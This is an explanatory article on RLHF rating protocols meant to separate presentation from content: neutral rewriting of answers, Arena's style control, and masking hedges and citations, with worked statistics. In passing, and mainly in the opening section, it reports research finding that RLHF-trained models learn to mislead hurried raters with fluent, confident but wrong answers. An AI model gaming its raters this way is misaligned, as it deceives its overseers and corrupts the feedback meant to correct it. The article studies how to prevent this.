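# Rating interfaces and rater training that separate presentation from content

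## Why polish earns approval, and how a fix is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward derived from people's judgements of its answers. The people who judge are called raters, and a language model in the same role is called an AI judge. A rater sees each answer whole, so a single verdict covers both content and presentation. Content is what the answer claims, whether those claims are true and whether they answer the question. Presentation is everything that could change while the claims stayed the same, such as tone, length, formatting and expressed confidence. Developers who train on ratings mostly want a verdict on content, and researchers have tried a number of rating protocols meant to keep presentation out of it. A rating protocol sets what raters see, what they have to decide and what help they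 get.

### From rating to reward

Training on ratings usually has three steps. First, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or give each answer a score. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge new answers. Finally, they train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer during training.

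The reward model scores each answer y to a prompt x with a number r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of paired comparisons, raters prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose two answers make the same claims and raters choose the more polished one 60 times in 100. A reward model that fits those ratings exactly scores the polished answer higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41, solely because of its polish.

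In the last step, developers usually add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. In the ideal case, a shift of Δr in the reward gap then multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δr/λ) (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). With λ set arbitrarily at 0.2, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the polished answer over the plain one by about 7.6. So a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that something similar happens with length, with RLHF greatly amplifying a slight skew towards long answers in the ratings.

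*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of an individual rater with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, normally the reward model's score. Developers optimize the training reward and use the human reward to monitor progress. A rating protocol is meant to bring the human reward closer to the true reward.

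### Tone is visible at once, facts take minutes

A rater notices tone from the first sentence, but checking a claim takes work. In one of Wen and colleagues' two tasks, raters saw a model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two options answered a question about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take an ordinary reader a quarter of an hour. In the other task, experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark's own suite has about 34.

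The programming task also gives a rough measure of how shallow the raters' checking was. The researchers built an automatic stand-in for the raters that ran only the two simplest tests. The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with the stand-in's verdicts (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). Laziness is a poor explanation, because the raters were skilled and were offered a cash bonus for being right.

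In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) give the general reason: annotators look for ways to make the task easier, and fluency is easier to judge than factual accuracy. Garbled answers are often wrong, so a rater with nothing else to go on would do better than chance by judging fluency. This shortcut fails when answers are fluent but wrong. Those are the answers that matter for training, because raters overlook more errors when an answer is assertive and, as Wen and colleagues found, approve more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data.

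Models trained on such data show the same leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges showed an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. Some of this skew may come from the models' own training rather than from raters.

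### The measures

To test whether a protocol helps, an experimenter needs a gold label for each answer, meaning a verdict to treat as true. Wen and colleagues used the consensus of three to five people with no time limit for the reading questions, and the full test suite for the programs. Both came from outside the hurried rating under study, which matters because if the gold label were the majority vote of similar raters under similar pressure, an error they all shared would count as correct.

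Accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that match the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, and it is the more important measure when studying polish. Comparing this rate between two models can be misleading, because one model's errors may be easier to spot. Wen and colleagues therefore computed it only on questions that both models got wrong.

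A false positive rate can fall for an uninteresting reason, which is that raters have started rejecting more of everything. Take 100 answers, 60 of them right and 40 wrong. Under the old protocol a rater approves 54 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Under the new protocol the same rater approves 42 right ones and 12 wrong ones. The false positive rate has dropped from 50% to 30%, which sounds like a success. But approval of right answers has dropped by the same 20 points, from 90% to 70%, and accuracy has slipped from 74% to 70%. Discernment is how well verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. In its simplest form it is the approval rate for right answers minus the false positive rate, and here it is 40 points both times. The rater has become stricter and no better at telling the answers apart. (Other formulas for discernment exist, and they can rank two protocols differently.)

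Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the rater would have done better without it. Measuring it also requires a group who do the task unaided. If that group picks the right option on 60% of a set of questions, and raters who first saw a wrong AI answer pick it on 35%, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. A false positive rate alone cannot show over-reliance, because the questions may have been hard.

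Agreement between raters is easy to compute because it needs no gold label, and it shows which judgements are difficult. Hosking and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request, and 0.64 on whether an answer contained factual errors. However, agreement is weak evidence of correctness. Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no verdict agree on 62.5% of items, and so do two who are each right 25% of the time. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI models, accounts for this ambiguity. Whenever judges agree, it treats correct labels and shared bias as competing explanations, and it uses the balance between them to decide whether another check is worthwhile.

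Throughput, the number of ratings completed per hour of rater time, measures the cost. A three-minute limit allows at least 20 ratings an hour, and a ten-minute limit at least six. A protocol that doubles the time per rating halves the number of ratings a fixed budget buys, so a fair test compares it with the old protocol using twice as many raters.

### Why more ratings do not cure a shared bias

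Twice as many raters would be a good purchase if their mistakes were unrelated. For five independent raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.75 this comes to about 90%. If a wrong answer is presented so well that each rater's chance of a right verdict drops to 40%, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. The table extends the calculation to larger groups, and its last column assumes that one item in five has such a polished wrong answer.

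| Raters per item | Majority right, ordinary items (p = 0.75) | Majority right, polished items (p = 0.40) | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 68% |
| 5 | 90% | 32% | 78% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 15% | 83% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

As more raters vote on each item, overall accuracy rises, then falls back towards 80%, the share of items where polish does not mislead most raters. Extra votes move the result for every item towards the answer most raters are inclined to give.

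Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives the optimistic case. If each voter is more likely right than wrong and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* surveys later versions with more realistic premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise notoriously violated, and they prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds beat small groups but remain fallible. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely wrong than right. If shared circumstances only add noise and never push voters' chance of being right below one half, voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly. How often polish pushes raters below one half has to be measured.

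*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured shared error among AI judges. It tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority label from 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

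Kohli also estimates that ten sampled human labels are worth roughly 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This is probably an overestimate, because the gold label in that data is the human majority, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that human errors tend in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, raters who were less consistent with themselves gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Random noise would have left the two groups with similar averages. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. There was no gold label, so the result shows a systematic difference but not which group was right. Harm is also a matter of values in a way that a program's correctness is not.

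A team led by the economist Drazen Prelec showed that asking people how many others will agree with them can recover the right answer when most of the crowd is wrong, as Scientific American's *Hive Mind* described. The method asks the crowd a different question, so it is a new protocol rather than just more votes.

### Working conditions as a shared cause

Polish can bias many raters in the same direction, and so may their working conditions. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists attention span, emotions and decision fatigue among the causes of annotators' mistakes, and Ghafouri and colleagues add that time pressure encourages snap judgements. Raters at one vendor often share pay, schedule and workload, so these conditions may affect all their judgements in the same way.

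Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk turn this into a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They call a lasting change in raters' condition during the work, such as strain from reading distressing material, a rater state shift. If a fraction f of ratings come from raters in that condition, and it moves their preference by δ, the average preference moves by fδ, however many ratings there are. For example, if a fifth of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.12. Correlation between raters also makes the average less precise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of 48 independent raters. The inputs in both examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

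Specifically, they guess that strained raters favour answers that open with emotional acknowledgement, validate without conditions and put off practical advice. The audit checks finished models for that pattern using 200 prompts (fifty each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases), with at least five sampled answers per prompt. It compares features such as how early validation appears. The planned pilot compares three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. The two researchers acknowledge that even a clear result would show only that the features can be measured and vary with the kind of prompt. Linking the pattern to raters would require rating logs, which companies hold, to check whether preferences drift within a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, once topic, model version and changes of instructions are accounted for. The evidence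 of strain so far comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, so the hypothesis is plausible but untested. The framework does not test the further claim that tired raters rely more on polish in particular.

### Where a protocol can act

A protocol can change the answers raters see, either by rewriting both in one neutral style or by masking hedges, confidence markers and citations. Raters then need no extra skill or willpower to ignore these cues, because they are gone. But the cues may carry information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case from reward modelling in which two methods of removing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences, and more than doubled failures on prompts where people had wanted the longer answer.

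A rating protocol can change the question raters are asked. Raters may score correctness and style separately, score one answer at a time instead of comparing two, or judge an answer claim by claim. They still see most of the polish, so the protocol relies on the narrower question to direct their attention past it. Splitting an answer into claims also partly changes what raters see, because a bare list of claims loses most of the answer's tone.

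A fix can change the information raters have by supplying a reference answer, requiring them to check sources, or displaying evidence. These changes address the cause described above most directly because they make facts easier to verify. They also add reading time, and raters may come to trust the supplied material as uncritically as they trusted the polish.

A fix can instead change the rater through warnings or training, which leaves the interface alone and can cost very little per rating. Discernment matters most as a measure here, because a rater who has just been told that some answers are persuasive but wrong can lower the false positive rate simply by approving fewer answers.

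## Rewriting answers in one neutral style before raters compare them

Neutral rewriting removes the polish from both answers before a rater sees them. A language model restates each answer in the same tone, the same format and roughly the same length, and a check then confirms that the claims are unchanged. Raters compare only the rewrites, but their preference is recorded as a preference between the originals. If two answers make the same claims, their rewrites should be nearly identical and raters should split about evenly, so the reward model has no preference for polish to learn.

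### The procedure

The rewriter should receive a fixed instruction and one answer at a time, because a model that sees both answers could copy a fact from one into the other. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of AI judges, also rewrote each answer separately, to make it more polished. Its instruction let GPT-4o change word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but not add, remove or modify any claim, number, argument or conclusion. A neutral version would keep those prohibitions and replace the request for polish with a target style, such as plain sentences with no greeting, headings or bold type.

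Length is the hardest feature to equalize. A rewriter can't make an answer with twelve claims the same length as an answer with three without cutting claims or padding. The permitted length range therefore has to be wide, and some of the remaining difference reflects how much each answer covers. Hedges are also hard to standardize, because deleting "probably" removes a confidence marker but can also change the claim.

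Rewriting an answer in a neutral style should not fill in content the answer lacks. *SGHA* (2026), which presents a system that proposes research problems, converted proposals from several systems into one template before AI judges scored them, and hid which system had written each. If a system had produced no evaluation plan, that field was marked as not provided. Filling it in would have credited the proposal with work it did not contain.

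The content check must confirm that the rewrite keeps every claim in the original and adds none. Each claim must also keep its meaning, because a small change of wording can correct a mistake. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate research ideas, two annotators examined a random sample of 320 originals and their restyled versions. They assessed whether each restyled version preserved the research question, mechanism, variables, constraints, method and contribution, whether the idea still seemed equally good, and whether the differences were mainly stylistic.

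### A worked example

Suppose a user asks why the Moon always shows the same face to Earth. One model gives a wrong answer that sounds confident, and another gives a correct answer that looks careless.

| | Original | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong) | Great question! The explanation is beautifully simple: **the Moon does not rotate on its axis.** Because it never turns, one side is permanently fixed towards Earth, while the other stays forever hidden. | The Moon does not rotate on its axis. One side therefore always faces Earth, and the other side stays hidden. |
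| Answer B (right) | it does spin, just once per orbit (27 days ish) so the same side ends up pointing at us the whole time | The Moon rotates on its axis once per orbit, which takes about 27 days. The same side therefore always faces Earth. |

A hurried rater comparing the original answers may choose the one that looks like an encyclopedia entry. In the rewrites, the only conspicuous disagreement is whether the Moon rotates, so the rater can spend the available time on that.

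A rewrite of B would fail the check if it dropped the 27 days or introduced the term "tidal locking". A rewrite that corrects an error is harder to catch. If the rewriter changed A's first sentence to "The Moon does not rotate relative to Earth", the sentence would become true, and a quick reader could mistake the change for a paraphrase.

Repairs matter because the gold label belongs to the original answer. Say that after faithful rewriting raters approve 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and that the rewriter repairs one wrong answer in ten. The false positive rate is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%. In those extra cases the raters correctly judge the text in front of them, and training still rewards the model for its original mistake. (A model trained for long enough might even learn which mistakes the rewriter tends to fix.)

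### Rewriters change more than style

Telling a model not to change an answer's content does not prevent it from doing so. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates verbosity with two versions of a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The short version mentions cardiovascular health, muscles and stress. The verbose version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that cortisol levels fall. Someone who prefers the verbose version may want those facts rather than the extra length.

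In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in reward models. They wanted to measure how strongly a reward model responds to one feature of an answer, and they tested their method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 after it. Taken at face value, this increase would mean that the reward model gives reviews lower scores for starting with a vowel.

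Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. Let R be the reward, and let Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) be rewrites of answer y without and with the feature. For an answer that has the feature at the start, the single-rewrite estimate of its effect is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and the double-rewrite estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

In the second formula, GPT-4o has rewritten both texts, so both have corrected spelling. The misspelled review scored −5.6 again once GPT-4o had put the vowel back. The single-rewrite estimate for that review is −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate is 0, the correct value. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length. As the researchers made long reviews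 more positive on average, the single-rewrite estimate again changed, while the double-rewrite estimate held steady.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Those changes must also shift the reward by an amount that does not depend on the feature.

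When raters compare two different answers, rewriting both in a neutral style already partly protects the comparison from the rewriter's habits, because they appear in both. An experimenter who wants to measure how much raters respond to polish itself can use a full double rewrite, in which raters compare a plain rewrite of an answer with a polished rewrite of that plain rewrite.

When one answer is wrong and the other is right, the rewriter may accidentally fix the wrong answer's mistake. Neither arrangement cancels the advantage this gives the wrong answer, because the right answer has no mistake to fix. A second pass also adds another chance to alter a claim. If each pass alters 2% of answers, two passes alter about 4%.

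### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to build pairs of answers meant to differ in only one of five features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. Online workers judged the first four features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness, where the questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models and three AI judges rated pairs built in the same way.

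On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. People preferred the jargon-heavy version in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. AI judges picked the more sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

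When little else separated the two answers, people mostly chose the shorter and plainer one. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, where answers differed in many ways at once, the preferred answer was the jargon-heavy one 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used jargon. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. That is mildly encouraging for neutral rewriting, which also removes competing differences. But the online workers had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful. The study also had no gold labels, so it doesn't show that people who prefer plain answers are better at spotting false ones.

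The researchers also used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. This added several hundred training examples in which, say, the jargon-heavy answer lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the improvement was uneven, and the models' scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, barely changed.

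| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. Vagueness is arguably a matter of content, because a vague answer makes fewer checkable claims, so jargon is the only clear case of a corrected presentation bias. The researchers attribute the results for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the models' initial preference for those features was no stronger than people's.

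### Fusing two answers into one shared wording

A stricter form of rewriting gives both answers identical wording except where they disagree. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) created such texts for *Fairness or Fluency?*, which studied why AI judges favour answers in English. One possible explanation was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. To measure the perplexity of an answer's substance separately from its phrasing, they first had the judge model answer each question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then wrote two versions of that reply, one with the correct multiple-choice option inserted and one with an incorrect option. They instructed it to keep the rest of the text identical and free of clues to the answer.

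The published example breaks that last rule. The question is what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible. The correct option refers to the action "apart from its effects", while under the incorrect one it is permissible "only because of its effects". GPT-4.1 ended both versions with "regardless of its consequences", which fits the correct option but contradicts the incorrect one. A rater could reject the wrong answer for inconsistency without knowing anything about ethics.

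Zhou and colleagues used the fused texts only to compute perplexity. The AI judges chose between the ordinary options, so the experiment does not show whether fusion improves verdicts. The researchers also say there were too many fused texts to check by hand. Fusion works most naturally when two answers differ in one short phrase, since two long explanations that follow different reasoning have no shared sentence to fit into.

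### Adjusting the votes afterwards

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, took a statistical route. Voters see the original answers, and the site estimates the effect of style from the votes and subtracts it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

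P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each model has a strength β, which sets its place in the ranking. Each z measures how the two answers differ on one style feature: length in tokens, or the number of Markdown headers, bold elements or lists. Each γ measures how strongly that difference sways voters. A logistic regression on all the votes estimates every β and γ together.

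The difference on a feature f is (f_left − f_right)/(f_left + f_right), which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the two answers' combined total. Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by about 0.33.

| Feature | γ with all four features | γ with Markdown features only | γ with length only |
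|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

The length coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one normalized unit has a 56% chance of winning (odds of e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1). An answer with one more unit of lists has about a 51% chance.

The adjustment reordered the 2024 leaderboard considerably, though a version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the leader. The votes have no gold labels, so nobody can tell from them whether the adjusted order is more accurate.

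The site, now called Arena, still uses the method. Its dataset includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted version the default for search, because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The wording implies that the adjusted version was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 the site added terms for two more biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

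### Unlisted features and lost quality

Regression can correct only for features that someone thought to list. Suppose a confident tone raises an answer's log-odds of winning a vote by 0.2, and one model always sounds confident while its rivals do not. If the regression has no term for tone, it adds that 0.2 to the model's strength β. The model then appears strong enough to beat an equally good rival 55% of the time.

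The same thing happens between two style features, lists and length. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when length is left out and 0.031 when it is included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a response to length or to something that goes with it.

Adjusting for more features helps up to a point. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment. The rival leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for loading time, which rewriting can't change. Rewriting has an advantage with features nobody has listed, because an instruction to write plainly can remove quirks of tone without naming them.

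Style control can also make the opposite error and subtract real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation on a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better. If voters reward the explanation, the regression gives length some of the credit. When a model's answers average one unit longer than its rivals', style control lowers its strength by about 0.25 relative to theirs. If half of the length coefficient reflects fuller explanations, half of that deduction penalizes thoroughness. Emotional tone raises the same difficulty, and Arena's *sentiment control* concedes that positive sentiment may go with better answers. LMSYS hoped to settle such questions with randomized trials of length and formatting.

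Style control also corrects only the ranking, not the individual votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes can still learn to favor polish. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026, *BIASREDUCER*) tested five reward models on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of style-conflict pairs they built from the site's votes. Four of the five picked the preferred answer less than half the time, and the average was about 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

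Liu and colleagues then used rewrites that lengthened or shortened answers to find how each model represents length internally, and did the same for other features. They edited each model's final scoring layer to make the score depend less on length and the other features. This raised average accuracy on these pairs by 18.0 points to about 51%, still little better than chance. The better of two retraining methods raised it by 4.8 points.

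### A missing trial

No known trial has checked human raters' judgments of neutral rewrites against gold labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had people judge rewritten pairs, but only for preference. The argument that neutral rewriting helps people tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore based on the mechanism, and the size of the benefit is unknown.

The closest evidence with known correct marks comes from AI judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested them on students' mathematical solutions, which are usually less tidy than a model's. The researchers took 72 solutions on which the judge had been badly wrong, by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format with the reasoning preserved. The judge was still badly wrong on 88.9% of them and gave the exact mark on only two (2.8%). It had failed mainly because it could not follow the reasoning, not because the presentation was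 untidy. Likewise, plainer wording will not give human raters the time or knowledge they lack to check a claim.

A trial with human raters would be cheap. Researchers would set gold labels on the original answers, then randomly assign raters to see either the originals or rewrites of them. Detecting a drop in the false positive rate from 50% to 40% with 80% power would take about 390 ratings of wrong answers in each group, assuming independent ratings. Testing whether discernment improves would take as many ratings of right answers, bringing the total to about 1,560. At three minutes each, that is 78 hours of rater time, or roughly $1,200 at the $15 an hour that the workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* earned.

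### Costs

The extra model calls cost very little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. At that price, the two rewrites needed for a pair of answers cost about a quarter of a cent, while three minutes of a rater's time costs 75 cents at $15 an hour. The rewriting can run before the rater starts work, and it may save the rater time if the rewrites are shorter than the originals.

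The content check costs more. If a person spends 90 seconds on each answer, checking a pair takes three minutes, which halves throughput if rating the pair also takes three minutes. Checking a sample is cheaper, but it only estimates how often the rewriter alters claims and would miss any alterations in the rest. Even if a sample of 320 answers contained no alterations, the true rate could still be almost 1%. An AI model could check every pair cheaply, but it might not flag plausible corrections that the rewriter made.

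Style can also be a legitimate part of what a user wants. Someone who asks for a condolence letter or a poem is asking mostly for style, and a neutral rewrite would remove what raters are supposed to judge. Clear ordering and well-chosen tables also help users understand factual answers. If every rating came from neutral rewrites, the reward model would learn nothing about these qualities, and an answering model's answers could become harder to read without losing any reward. Developers who use this method therefore still need to collect some ratings of the original answers.

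## Hiding confidence markers, hedges and citations from raters

Masking deletes the words and marks that signal how reliable an answer is, and leaves everything else as the model wrote it. It removes phrases such as "certainly" and "I'm not sure" before the rater reads the answer. It can also remove citations, or hide them until the rater has given a first verdict. Raters overlook more errors in assertive answers, so deleting assertive wording may help them catch more. Because masking involves no paraphrase, it is much less likely than rewriting to correct a mistake by accident. But it removes less than rewriting does, since length, headings and flattery all remain.

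### One sentence under the mask

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened.

| Version | What the rater reads |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm not sure, but the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 (source: museum website). |
| Hedge deleted | The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 (source: museum website). |
| Citation hidden | I'm not sure, but the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. |
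| Both removed | The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. |

If the model had written "The Sydney Harbour Bridge certainly opened in 1932", deleting "certainly" would produce the same sentence as the last row. In the staged version, the rater judges that bare sentence, then sees the source and may revise the verdict. The developer keeps both verdicts to measure the citation's effect. If revealing citations raises approval of wrong answers as much as approval of right ones, the citations are making answers more appealing without helping raters tell right from wrong.

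Deleting words, like rewriting them, can change a claim, so a mask should remove only hedges about the speaker's knowledge. It should keep the "may" in "the drug may cause drowsiness", which is part of the claim. If the whole answer is "I don't know", masking leaves nothing to rate.

Finding the phrases also takes some work. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compiled 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty from models' answers and matched them with text patterns. They needed six rounds to get the matching above 90% accuracy, and they warn that other kinds of text may need a different list.

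### When confidence is evidence

Whether masking helps depends on whether the model's expressed confidence tracks its correctness. Take 100 answers, 70 of them right, where the model states 60 confidently and hedges the other 40. If the model is well calibrated, the answers might divide like this:

| Calibrated | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Hedged | 16 | 24 | 40% |

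If its confidence is only a manner of speaking, they divide like this:

| Uncalibrated | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Hedged | 28 | 12 | 70% |

A rater with no time to check anything might approve the confident answers and reject the hedged ones. That rater is right about 78 of the calibrated model's answers and 54 of the uncalibrated model's. With the markers masked, the rater's best policy is to approve everything, which is right for 70 answers from each model. Masking therefore makes this rater right about eight fewer of the calibrated model's answers and sixteen more of the uncalibrated model's.

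Raters who do check some facts face the same trade-off. A hedge should multiply a rater's odds that the answer is right by

P(hedge | right) / P(hedge | wrong).

For the calibrated model, this ratio is (16/70)/(24/30), or about 0.29, so a hedge should lower the odds from 7:3 to 2:3. For the uncalibrated model, the ratio is 1, so a hedge should not change the odds. Masking hedges makes every rater behave as though the ratio were 1.

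The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 fell between the two tables, nearer the second. On multiple-choice questions with four options, under prompts that mostly asked the models how certain they were, answers with a confident marker were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Confident markers appeared in about 20% of answers and hedges in about 14%. On those averages, a rater who rejected every marked answer would have judged about 56% of them correctly, and one who approved the confident answers and rejected the hedged ones would have judged about 59% correctly, so confidence was only weak evidence of correctness. These figures are out of date, and a developer considering a mask would need to measure the current model, probably more than once, since training can change how well its confidence tracks its correctness.

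### What hedges did to people's accuracy

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies of hedging, suggests that the two tables are incomplete. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, adapted from Copilot in Bing replies from July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

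Even so, people who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of questions correctly, versus 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without hedges. People who saw general hedges scored 67.9%, but the difference from unhedged answers could be due to chance. People with no AI answers did best, at 74.2%. On the four questions where the AI was wrong, unhedged answers cut accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%, an over-reliance of about 32 points.

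An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong. Since every question had two options, its accuracy figures convert directly into how often people agreed with the AI:

| Group | Answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person hedges | Hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
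| General hedges | Unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| General hedges | Hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

The last column corresponds to discernment, and it rises only slightly. Most of what a general hedge did was make people stricter.

An uninformative hedge probably helps by prompting people to check the answer. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The hedges may also have made people more cautious about unhedged answers. On those answers, the first-person group did better than the group that saw no hedges (73.6% correct against 63.9%), although the two figures come from separately fitted models, so the comparison is rough. If hedges do prompt checking, masking one removes that prompt as well as a piece of evidence. A paid rater with a three-minute limit and no search engine would have less opportunity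 to check, and nobody in this experiment was rating answers for training.

The same first-person hedges lowered people's stated intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A protocol that asks people which answer they prefer could therefore penalize the wording that made them more accurate.

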